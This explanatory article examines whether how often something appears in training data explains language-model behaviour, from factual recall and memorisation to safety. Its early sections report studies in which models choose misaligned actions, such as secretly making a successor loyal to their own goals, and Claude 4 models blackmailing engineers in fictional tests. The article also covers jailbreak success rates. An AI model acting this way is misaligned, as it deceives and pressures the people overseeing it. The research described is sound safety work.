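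It is harder to test whether counts explain safety behaviour than whether they explain a model's answers about birthplaces. We can count mentions of Dante by searching for his name, but the concept of "an AI that deceives people" has no name to search for. A whole novel can describe such an AI without using the words "AI" or "deceive".

Texts about the same behaviour can also differ in their attitude to it. A paper that warns about deceptive AI, a thriller in which the deception works and a company's promise that its assistant never lies may share most of their keywords. It isn't obvious which would make a model more deceptive. The paper condemns the behaviour, but it still states that AI systems behave this way.

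Post-training then changes safety behaviour directly. Developers train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, but they have no reason to retrain them on facts such as where Dante was born.

### What a figure of 9.30% measures

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested self-fulfilling misalignment by training models on different amounts of text about AI. To find the text about AI already in their training data, the researchers searched it for a list of words they had written. The search flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which came from the web collection DCLM, and 7.88% of the midtraining data.

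Some terms flag a document on their own, including AI companies such as OpenAI, fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and technical terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". A document without any of these terms matches only if it contains both one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "ai" or "robot", and a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". The search ignores capitals. The two words can be anywhere in the document, so longer documents are more likely to match by accident.

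The 9.30% is therefore the share of the data that contains certain words. That text covers much more than misbehaving AI, and some of it isn't about AI at all. An electrician's guide to transformers would probably match, as would a profile of the artist Ai Weiwei that calls his work dangerous. One of the most common triggers was the pair "agents" and "risk", which also appears in writing about infections and chemicals. Many of the flagged documents are about biology and ecology. One flagged podcast transcript goes from an advertisement for a networking course to a remark about humans fighting another intelligent species.

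Tice and colleagues accepted these false matches to miss as little as possible. They labelled 529 documents by hand and designed the list to catch all 230 that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The 9.30% partly reflects that limit. With a 5% limit, they would presumably have written a shorter list and reported a smaller figure.

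Correcting for precision and recall would give a better estimate. Recall is probably high, although the researchers measured it on the documents they had designed the list to catch. They don't report precision. If half the flagged text were about AI, the corrected share would be about 4.7%, and if a fifth were, it would be 1.9%. Reading 200 flagged documents would be enough to distinguish these cases. The over-count matters less for the experiment, because the goal was to remove nearly all discussion of AI.

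### Training models on good and bad examples of AI

The four main models had 6.9 billion parameters each and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One used the unfiltered data. For another, the researchers replaced every flagged document with a repeat of an unflagged one. The other two used the unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which other language models wrote in forms such as news reports, research papers and stories. In these documents an AI faces a dilemma, and it chooses the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

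The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. For each article question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. They generated none for the textbook questions, so they could use those to check whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the added text.

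The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It includes four more models that received the synthetic documents only late in training. The last column shows results on the article questions after post-training, using a prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training |
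|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Bad examples after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Good examples after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Because the researchers controlled the training data, the results show that text about AI affected how the base models answered. Good examples had by far the largest effect of the three main changes, and this effect carried over to the textbook questions.

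The smaller differences are less certain. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the scores of 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Each model cost about $35,000, so the researchers could afford only one training run for each dataset. Their margins of error cover different wordings of the prompt but not differences between runs, and a second run on the same data might have changed a score by several points. Filtering also removed a lot of science and software writing, which may have affected the filtered model's answers in other ways.

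### Why more mentions didn't mean more of the behaviour

The filtered model was trained on the least text about misbehaving AI, and the model with added bad examples on the most. The unfiltered model and the model with added good examples fell in between, with the same amount of ordinary web text on the subject. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added good examples, so the number of bad examples does not by itself determine behaviour.

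A word list would do even worse at predicting the results. The good examples often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action before rejecting it, so they contain many of the same words as the bad ones. The list would probably flag nearly all the synthetic documents of both kinds, giving an estimate that text about AI made up about 10% of the pretraining data for both the model that scored 51% and the one that scored 9%.

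Counting good and bad examples separately might explain why adding 1% of good examples had so much more effect than adding 1% of bad ones. Studies of factual knowledge find that accuracy follows the logarithm of a count, so the effect of adding examples depends on how many times larger the count becomes. If bad examples already made up half of the flagged text, or 4.65% of the data, adding 1% would increase them by only about a fifth. If they made up a fiftieth of the flagged text, the same addition would multiply them by more than six. Good examples were rare among the documents that the researchers labelled by hand, so the added ones may have multiplied their total many times over. But nobody has counted either kind in the original data, so the proportional increases are unknown.

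Even separate counts can't explain some of the other results. The rise from 45% to 51% did not extend to the textbook questions, where the models with and without the added bad examples both scored 40%. Yet the same kind of document raised the textbook score to 60% when it appeared only in midtraining. The 40% model with the added examples was trained on all the bad examples that the 60% model was, plus another 5 billion tokens of them during pretraining, so it showed less of the behaviour despite training on eleven times as much of this text. Its misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, although bad examples were as common in the data as before, and the researchers couldn't explain the drop.

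Post-training reversed the order of some models. The model given bad examples throughout ended up at 21%, below both the filtered model (28%) and the unfiltered model (34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that this may resemble a finding in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that extra undesirable text early in training makes the undesirable behaviour easier to target in post-training. A model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may learn more easily to avoid it. However, the models given bad examples only late in training stayed worse than the unfiltered one, at 42% and 43%.

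Therefore, someone who knew only that a corpus contained an extra 1% of text about misbehaving AI could not predict whether the finished assistant would behave better or worse than one trained without that text.

Ordinary training can also produce low scores without the synthetic documents. With the same prompt, the post-trained OLMo 2 7B chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, slightly less often than the model with good examples throughout. DCLM also makes up most of OLMo 2's pretraining data, which suggests that DCLM's web text about AI didn't prevent a low score. But the two models had different later training, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference in their scores.

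### Attempts to repeat the result

In March 2026, OpenAI tested the same kind of intervention on a larger scale in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, using three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. Before reasoning training, one version received about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' good examples, another received as many tokens of bad examples, and the third received neither. None had any safety training afterwards, so the researchers could isolate the documents' effect.

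On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and the scores much better overall. On tests that used realistic conversations, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On one of these tests, about difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

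OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. If so, the number of documents about AI behaviour would matter in some settings whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. The 340 million tokens may also have been too few. Either way, the results suggest that much of the original effect depends on how closely the test resembles the added documents, a possibility Tice and colleagues also raise. They found that stories about friendly AI companions, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with one added, worked much less well than the synthetic documents despite containing more tokens.

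*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of midtraining with that of later examples, using an invented setting in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. The model was midtrained on documents about dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or maximised profit, then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the motive from its midtraining at least 90% of the time.

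They then repeated the experiment with 164 of the 8,192 examples changed to favour the other motive. The model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. The changed examples contained either 45,000 or 80,000 tokens (the paper gives both figures), so the model had read at least 2,000 times as much text in favour of the charter as against it. Across three models, changing these later examples generally affected behaviour more than large changes in the amount of midtraining.

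The model could still describe the charter, and its stated preference was for following rules over making a profit. Counts may therefore predict a model's knowledge of a behaviour, and even its stated preferences, without predicting its actions. An analyst who measures safety by asking a model about its values could find a strong relationship between frequency and safety that disappears when the model has to act.

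The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly called pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment in a blog post and said that post-training matters much more. The charter experiment supports that view for one artificial task, but it also shows that pretraining-style documents can determine the outcome when later training does not settle it.

Anthropic gives more weight to pretraining in explaining why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, conclude that safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They say it "most likely" learned from science fiction to expect such behaviour. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on 14 million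 tokens of stories about well-behaved AI reduced misbehaviour.

This is reasonable evidence that the model's general expectations about AI affected its behaviour. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem, because the researchers didn't count science fiction stories in the pretraining data or train a model without them. Good stories could also improve behaviour even if the problem had another cause.

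### Separating amount from content

The amount of training data can affect a model's behaviour when the content stays the same. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which an AI turns down a chance to misbehave and explains why. The model misbehaved in about 3% of test cases after training on about 30 million tokens, and in about 1% after training on about 85 million.

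Changing the content had a much larger effect. They got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. During preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave. Leaving out that step raised the misbehaviour rate to 19%. A count of conversations about ethical dilemmas would be about the same with or without the rewriting.

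Baines and colleagues also held the amount of text fixed while they changed its content. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in midtraining but not in the later examples. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53%. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed a model following the two rules with the same number of tokens describing such behaviour in general terms. A single count of documents about a rule would combine demonstrations and descriptions, although they had different effects.

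### Filtering and rewriting harmful text

Filtering should work best when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. If a dangerous procedure is absent from the training data and the model can't work it out, the model can't explain it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested this by removing text about dangerous knowledge from pretraining data. Tice and colleagues cite it among the studies showing that careful filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen technical subject. This fits the studies of factual knowledge, in which models rarely learn facts that hardly appear in their training data.

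Refusing a harmful request is different, because the model has to recognise that the request is harmful. Removing all harmful text may remove the examples it needs to learn this. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore combined filtering with other methods. They scored web pages for harmfulness, then had a language model rewrite harmful ones to explain the dangers or the history. They also turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into lessons about ethics. They marked harmful passages with a special tag, which their software could use to steer the finished model away from unsafe answers.

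Together, these changes cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The result shows that changes to pretraining can make a large difference to safety, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having less harmful text, because the researchers also added more than 100 billion tokens of new material and changed the method for selecting the model's output words.

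A model can also learn to give harmful answers that its training data never contained. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, showed this with small models trained on an invented world of medicines and their effects. They removed every statement that met their definition of harmful, so the count of such statements in the training data was zero. Under pressure, the models still gave harmful answers in 31% to 43% of cases, because they could form them by combining harmless statements.

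Removing all mention of bad outcomes brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%, because many of those mentions were useful facts. Li and colleagues got a better result by keeping the facts and inserting a short label after each passage, marking it as safe or unsafe. This reduced harmful answers to between 2% and 8%, with accuracy at 75%. The labels also helped in a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on real web text.

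An analyst who uses counts to explain a model's harmful answers would need to include the harmless facts from which the model could derive those answers. Researchers can list these facts for an invented world, but nobody knows how long the list would be for the real web.

### When the model reads the text

Tice and colleagues' experiment includes a fairly clean test of timing. Some models received 500 million tokens of synthetic documents during midtraining, and others received the same documents in a short extra stage afterwards. The later stage raised misaligned choices on the article questions from 67% to 74% when the documents gave bad examples, and lowered them from 6% to 1% when they gave good ones. The content and amount were the same, so the difference probably comes from how recently the models were trained on the documents or how concentrated the documents were. They made up half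 the text in the extra stage, compared with 1% in midtraining.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing over a longer period. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten pages and refusals from *Safety Pretraining*. They gave some models this safety material from the start and limited others to safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training, or throughout.

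In ordinary use, the safest base models were those that started receiving the material 20% or 60% of the way through training. The model that received it from the start was trained on the most of it but was not the safest, so the amount alone does not explain safety. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which again suggests that some contact with harmful subjects is useful. After further training on maths problems, starting at about 20% gave the best results.

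Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting later also means training on less of the material, so their experiment doesn't fully isolate timing. But safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of material, which rules out a simple count as the explanation. The best starting point also depended on how the model generated its answers. Starting at the beginning worked best when the researchers used the harmfulness tags to steer the model. No count can explain that difference, because it appears when the same trained model generates text in two ways.

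### Why a single refusal is hard to attribute to data

Even a careful reading of training data often fails to show how a model will behave. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to read samples of fine-tuning data and predict which kinds of misbehaviour would increase. The models' AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Another system reached 0.80 by combining an AI's ratings of the data with records of how often each kind of misbehaviour had emerged in other models. Counts contain much less information than the full text, so an analyst shouldn't expect counts alone to give better predictions than reading the text.

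Chance differences between training runs also limit this comparison. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pattern of which harmful requests succeed correlates at 0.811 between models with different pretraining seeds (the number that sets a model's random starting values and the order of its data), and at 0.779 between models that also differ in their data recipe.

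Changing the data therefore made little more difference than a new run on the same data would have. Suppose a model refuses one request and grants a similar one, and an analyst attributes the difference to the first subject being more common in the corpus. Another model trained on the same corpus might do the opposite, even though the counts would be the same. The analyst's explanation could still be right, but one refusal from one model is almost no evidence for it.

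The overall rate of failures is easier to connect to data. Chang and colleagues attribute about 49% of the variation in that rate to the data recipe, with a wide uncertainty range of 12% to 70%. Their models had only a billion parameters and all received the same kind of safety training. The recipes were general pretraining mixes, so removing a whole subject might have a larger effect on requests about that subject.

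To attribute refusals to frequency, an analyst should therefore compare average refusal rates over many requests about common and rare subjects, preferably in several training runs on the same data. The public DataDecide models, which Chang and colleagues used, allow this because they include three runs for each of 25 data recipes. They are base models, so the analyst would first have to give each one the same safety training.

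## Testing whether frequency is the cause

If a model gives the correct birthplaces of famous poets but not of obscure ones, frequency may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in other ways. There are six main alternatives to the frequency explanation, and an analyst can look for signs of each.

| Rival | How it could produce the same pattern | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
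| Question difficulty | Questions about rare subjects are harder | The gap remains when the model can read the answer in a passage |
| Fame | Famous subjects come up more in post-training, or have answers that are easier to guess | Among subjects with equal counts, those with more page views do better |
| Text quality | Common subjects have encyclopedia articles that state facts plainly | Among subjects with equal counts, those with more encyclopedia text do better |
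| Similarity between training and test items | The corpus contains the test questions or something close to them | Accuracy falls when someone rewords the questions |
| Diversity of contexts | Common subjects appear in more kinds of document | The number of distinct documents predicts better than the number of copies |
| Timing in training | The model trained on the common items more recently | Among items with equal counts, those with later mentions do better |

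A concept that is mentioned more often usually appears in more varied wording and is more likely to appear late in training. So if diversity or timing explains a gap, frequency may still have contributed, but adding a thousand copies of one document early in training would do little to close the gap.

Researchers use four designs to separate frequency from these rivals, listed here from weakest to strongest.

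| Design | Rules out | Costs | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for measured confounders | Rivals that the analyst has measured well | Little, as it uses existing models | Rivals that nobody measured |
| Comparing the same item across two models | Most properties of the item itself, such as its difficulty | Two open models whose public corpora differ | Other differences between the models |
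| Removing text and retraining | Fame and difficulty, which stay the same | Anything from a short stretch of training to a full run | Side effects of the removal, and mentions the search missed |
| Adding text at set doses | Nearly all the rivals, if chance decides the doses | A training run, though several experiments can share one | Whether natural text has the same effect |

This order assumes equal care. One removal experiment on a tiny model may be worth less than a good adjustment across thousands of facts.

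### Adjusting for measured confounders

Suppose an analyst asks a model for the birthplaces of 1,000 poets and uses page views to divide them into famous and obscure. The model gets these shares right:

| | Often mentioned | Rarely mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80% of 400 poets | 70% of 100 poets |
| Obscure | 50% of 100 poets | 40% of 400 poets |

Overall, accuracy is 74% for the often-mentioned poets and 46% for the others, a gap of 28 points. But most of the often-mentioned poets are also famous. To adjust for this, the analyst calculates what each column's accuracy would be if it had the same mix of famous and obscure poets as the whole sample:

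adjusted accuracy = Σ (accuracy in each fame group × that group's share of all poets).

This gives 65% and 55%, so the gap shrinks to 10 points. Some of that gap may still be due to fame, because page views measure fame imperfectly.

An analysis can also adjust for too much. If frequent mentions help a model represent a name clearly, and that clarity leads to right answers, then adjusting for clarity would hide part of the real effect of frequency.

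The size of an adjusted effect matters as much as its rank among the predictors. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a score that rises when the evidence for an answer differs between periods. It calls low answer frequency the dominant predictor of this score, but the partial R² is only about 0.021, which means that frequency accounts for about 2% of the variation the other predictors leave unexplained.

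### An early causal graph

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of adjustment to 32 models in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They considered retraining on altered data highly impractical, so they tried to estimate its effect from existing models.

They began by drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means the first directly affects the second. In their graph, facts about the world affect which names appear together. Those names combine with common wordings, such as "[X] is the capital of [Y]", to form sentences. The sentences make up the dataset, the dataset shapes the model, and the model and the test prompt produce the prediction.

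The graph shows what to adjust for. The wording, for example, affects both the sentences in the corpus and the test prompt, so it is a possible confounder when testing the effect of an exact sentence. For a cause X, an outcome Y and a suitable set of confounders Z, the adjustment is

P(Y if we set X) = Σ P(Y given X and Z = z) × P(Z = z),

which is the calculation for the poets in general form.

One study tested three shortcuts that a model might use to fill in a missing word: repeating the answer from a sentence in its training data, choosing the answer that most often appears with the prompt's wording, or choosing the answer that most often appears with the subject. In the study's corpus, the browser Safari appeared with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. A model using the last shortcut would answer "Apple" even to a prompt such as "Safari was sold to", so the study included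 prompts of this kind.

The table gives each estimated effect in percentage points. The last column, for example, shows how much more likely a model is to give an answer because that answer appears most often with the subject.

| Model | Exact sentence | Most common with the wording | Most common with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
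| MultiBERTs (average of 25) | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT (range of four) | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

As a check, the same calculation on untrained models with random weights gave estimates within half a point of zero in the last column. Some estimates in the middle column were off by as much as 3.6 points, so the smallest effects there may be noise. The averages also hide large differences between relations. For the MultiBERTs, the effect of appearing with the subject was 58 points for manufacturers and almost zero for occupations.

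All these estimates assume that the graph includes every confounder, which nobody can test. One likely omission is how common an answer is overall. The United States appears with many subjects because it appears so often in general, and a model that tends to guess common countries would often choose it. The adjustment would count this tendency as an effect of the country appearing with the subject.

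The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its models fill in blanks rather than write text, and because researchers have since found ways to retrain that take less compute. Causal graphs are still useful for planning such experiments. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) uses one to study whether a model can answer in Persian with facts it learned in English. Adding a fact in English may change nothing if the Persian text also states it, so the experiment removes the Persian statements and other easy clues.

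### Reading the same sentence with two models

Nik Khah measured the loss of an OLMo 2 model and a Pythia model of similar size on each of 747 sentences from six novels. Loss is low when a model predicts the text well. Giving both models the same sentences avoided comparing easy sentences with hard ones.

If copies in the training data matter, then when two models are trained on different corpora, the one whose corpus has more copies of a sentence should have the lower loss on it. The difference in loss should therefore correlate negatively with the difference in log counts. The sentence's difficulty largely cancels out because both losses are measured on the same words.

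One author's prose may also be easier for a model to predict than another's for reasons unrelated to how many copies are in its corpus. Suppose OLMo 2 is better than Pythia at predicting Herman Melville's prose, and its corpus also has more copies of *Moby Dick*. A comparison across all the books would then show a correlation even if the copies of individual sentences had no effect on the model. So Nik Khah compared each sentence only with others from the same novel, and calculated the correlation between the six books separately.

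| Pair | Within books | Between books |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B | −0.084 (p = 0.016) | −0.94 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 12B | −0.065 (p = 0.067) | −0.49 |

Within books, the count explains less than 1% of the variation in the difference between the two models' losses (0.084² ≈ 0.007). The margin of error is about 0.07, so the true correlation for the smaller pair could be anywhere from near zero to about twice the estimate.

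The between-book correlation of −0.94 would be unlikely to arise by chance, since only 6 of the 720 possible orderings of six books come at least that close to a perfect reversal. Nik Khah thinks it probably reflects the models' taste in authors, because memorisation normally grows with model size and this correlation was weaker for the larger pair. But that comparison is too uncertain to show whether the correlation weakens or strengthens with size. Taste is a reasonable explanation, though six books are too few to rule out memorisation.

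The within-book result may also understate the effect of exposure. Counts vary little within a book, and formatting differences add noise to them. Both pull the correlation towards zero. The 13B models ran at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise to their losses.

Nik Khah tested whether loss could distinguish real sentences from altered or absent ones, and found a clear signal only for sentences with more than about 1,000 copies. For OLMo 2 1B, the AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, so more copies didn't help below 1,000. The AUC was 0.83 for twelve famous lines with a median of 1,192 copies.

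But those lines are famous as well as frequent. All twelve are more common in OLMo 2's corpus than in Pythia's, the Pile, so none is frequent in Pythia's training data but rare in OLMo 2's. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the effect of exposure from that of fame at the counts where exposure seems to matter.

The models nearly always gave the author's wording a higher probability than a version with one word changed, such as "rather a week" for "quite a week", by a factor of about 1.5 per token. For the 1B and 7B models, this gap was about the same whether the original had one copy or several hundred, so it mostly reflects the author's better choice of word. For the famous lines, the gap grew with model size, from 0.55 at 1B to 0.93 at 13B on a logarithmic scale. The lines were equally famous whichever model was tested, so memorisation is the more likely reason for that growth,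 though twelve lines are too few to settle it.

### Why facts may behave differently from sentences

A model may need fewer than a thousand mentions to learn a fact, despite these results. Most of the loss on a sentence from *Dracula* comes from ordinary words that a model can predict after reading any English novel, whereas answering a question about Dante's birthplace correctly depends almost entirely on one name. Facts also appear in varied wording, which helps models learn them.

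Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, used invented events to compare memorising a text with learning the facts in it. They trained existing models either on structured lists of the facts or on news articles, blog posts and other documents about the same events. The models memorised the lists quickly, but training on lists improved their answers to questions about the events less than training on any of the other kinds of text did. There were fewer lists than documents, so the models saw each list more often, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of lack of variety. Still, it shows that a model can memorise a text without becoming much better at using the facts in it.

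The experiment also shows why such tests need controls. Accuracy rose only slightly less on questions about invented events that the researchers had left out of training than on questions about those they had included. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model learning what such stories are like. Without the left-out events, the researchers would have attributed all of it to knowledge of the events themselves.

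### Removing text and retraining

A removal experiment compares models trained with and without particular text. In the best-known example, Kandpal and colleagues removed relevant documents from C4, but they had to train a whole model again.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, reduced the compute needed for this kind of test by retraining only a short stretch. They took an early OLMo 2 checkpoint, changed the next batch of documents, and continued training for 500 steps (1B model) or 150 steps (7B). They targeted facts that the original model had first learned during that stretch.

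Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy on these facts, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Accuracy fell to that score only when every document that mentioned either name was replaced, which was 17% to 44% of the batch. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the models hadn't become worse in general.

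The experiment shows that co-occurrences help a model learn a fact, but that other text helps too. It can't show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from earlier co-occurrences, because the starting checkpoint had already been trained on them. Moving documents with both names into an earlier batch made the models learn facts sooner, which is further evidence that co-occurrences help.

Two runs with the same data and starting point still gave different results. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to noise from spreading the computation over several processors, so they repeated each of these runs five times.

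Removing text can also affect facts other than the ones it supports. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a small model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that supported the facts the first had learned. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. But the second model had lost 261 facts, and the published percentages imply that it had gained about 160 others. The researchers suggest that removing text about Warsaw, for instance, stops Warsaw from competing with Prague when the model has to name the Czech capital. Because gains offset losses, average accuracy can greatly understate the effect of removal on individual facts.

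### Adding text at set doses

A dose experiment is the strongest design because the researchers decide how often each item appears. If they invent the items and assign the doses at random, high-dose and low-dose items can't differ systematically in fame or difficulty. The tests with fictional people and with added stories about AI are dose experiments, and the test of CLIP with artificial pictures is close to one.

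An experiment that changes how often a concept appears may also change other things about the training data. For example, Chan and colleagues changed the subject matter as well as the counts when they evened out the mentions of countries.

The main obstacle is the cost of training models. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reduced it by putting ten experiments into one training run. They retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments changed 1.8%. In one experiment, they put the answers to benchmark questions in the training data. Including them four times raised the model's score on those questions by about 1 percentage point, and including them 144 times raised it by 19 points.

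Several experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a way to check this beforehand with short training runs, and found negligible interactions. Interactions may not be negligible when the added items resemble one another. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents containing invented four-digit codes, then ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to them. When every code appeared four times, the typical correct code ranked about 970th. When other codes appeared more often in the same run, codes that still appeared four times typically ranked first.

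A dose experiment therefore measures the effect of a dose in one mixture of text. It also does not show whether the effect is the same for real facts as for invented ones, which have no connection to anything else the model has learned.

### What a single count leaves out

Near-copies add to exposure but not to an exact count. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined passages that appear repeatedly in the Pile. Of those with 32 exact copies, 10% also had more than 32 near-copies, and the search was limited, so the true numbers are higher. According to *Merlin* (2026), the same research found that a near-copy adds about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. As a rough guide,

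effective copies ≈ exact copies + 0.8 × near-copies.

A passage with 32 of each would have about 58 effective copies. The 0.8 applies to memorising wording and may not hold for learning facts.

A model can have seen much of a text's content in training even when the count for that text is zero. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a standard test for whether a model has trained on a text wrongly flagged 99.7% of news articles that were absent from the training data but had near-copies in it. A simpler test, set to be wrong 5% of the time, gave false positives for 88% of texts with near-copies in the training data, but only 10% of those with paraphrases in different wording. Near-copies are therefore worth counting in a study of memorised wording, while paraphrases matter more in a study of a fact.

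Models can also reproduce text that has no exact match in their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word. After they removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, it could still complete up to 40% of the passages. When they removed all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1%, and the passages that remained were mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

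A search for near-copies of some of the passages that models still produced after exact copies were removed from the training data found them in every case, so the models were not inventing the text from nothing. The result is mainly a warning about experiments that delete only exact matches, because the behaviour may survive even if the deleted text was one of its causes.

Recall also depends on when in training an example appears. Schwarzschild and colleagues inserted the same codes eight times each, in either the first or the last fifth of training. The typical correct code ranked about 1,040th when inserted early and about 90th when inserted late. In tests on models that read images, later placement helped when the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed constant, but hurt when the learning rate shrank towards the end, as it does in most pretraining. Under the shrinking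 rate, wider gaps between two appearances also improved recall, perhaps because the first appearance then came while the learning rate was higher.

The text around an item can matter more than how often the item appears. When the input contained the code, so the model only had to copy it, 64 appearances left the correct code ranked little better than chance, but 16 were typically enough to rank it first when the input hid the code. These experiments fine-tuned existing models, so the exact figures may not apply to pretraining. They show why a model can learn one fact much better than another with the same count, since it may learn little from a document that stated the answer a line earlier.

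Text that never mentions a fact can also help a model learn it, but a count of the fact's appearances leaves out such text. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that adding background text improved results about as much as adding the same amount of paraphrased target material. Textbook-style text on the prerequisites helped most with questions that required inference, although it contained the answers no more often than other background text did.

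### Counting and influence methods

Instead of counting documents that mention a concept, an analyst can estimate how much each document changed the model's answer. Influence functions are the best-known way to do this. They approximate how the model's loss on an answer would change if one document were missing from training:

influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(d).

Here g(d) is the gradient for the document, the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters, and g(a) is the gradient for the answer. H describes how sharply the model's average loss curves in each direction, and using its inverse keeps the most sharply curved directions from dominating. A document has a large influence if training on it would push the model toward making the answer more probable.

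The documents that mention a fact are often not the ones that most influence a model's answer. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that BM25, a standard way of ranking documents by shared keywords, was better than influence estimates at finding documents that state a fact, but those documents weren't necessarily the ones that most affected the model's answer. The difference shrank as models grew and trained on more text.

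Sindlinger and colleagues looked at the ten most influential sentences for facts in their Wikipedia model. Only 19% mentioned both names in the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. For example, a sentence about Paris that never mentions France could rank above one that says Paris is the capital of France. This fits Nadkarni and colleagues' finding that learning stopped only when they removed documents with either name. These results suggest that co-occurrence counts miss some of the text that helps a model learn a fact.

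However, about a fifth of the sentences with the highest influence scores were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the method gives extra weight to names in very short sentences. The influence formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the loss can't improve, which is rarely true of language models.

Influence methods also have difficulty with facts that many documents state. If a thousand documents say that Dante was born in Florence, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may have a low influence even though the model would not know the fact without them. Counting the documents works well in this case. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) confirms that redundancy makes influence methods less accurate. It also notes that existing tests disagree about whether these methods beat BM25, and that the tests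 differ in too many ways to show why.

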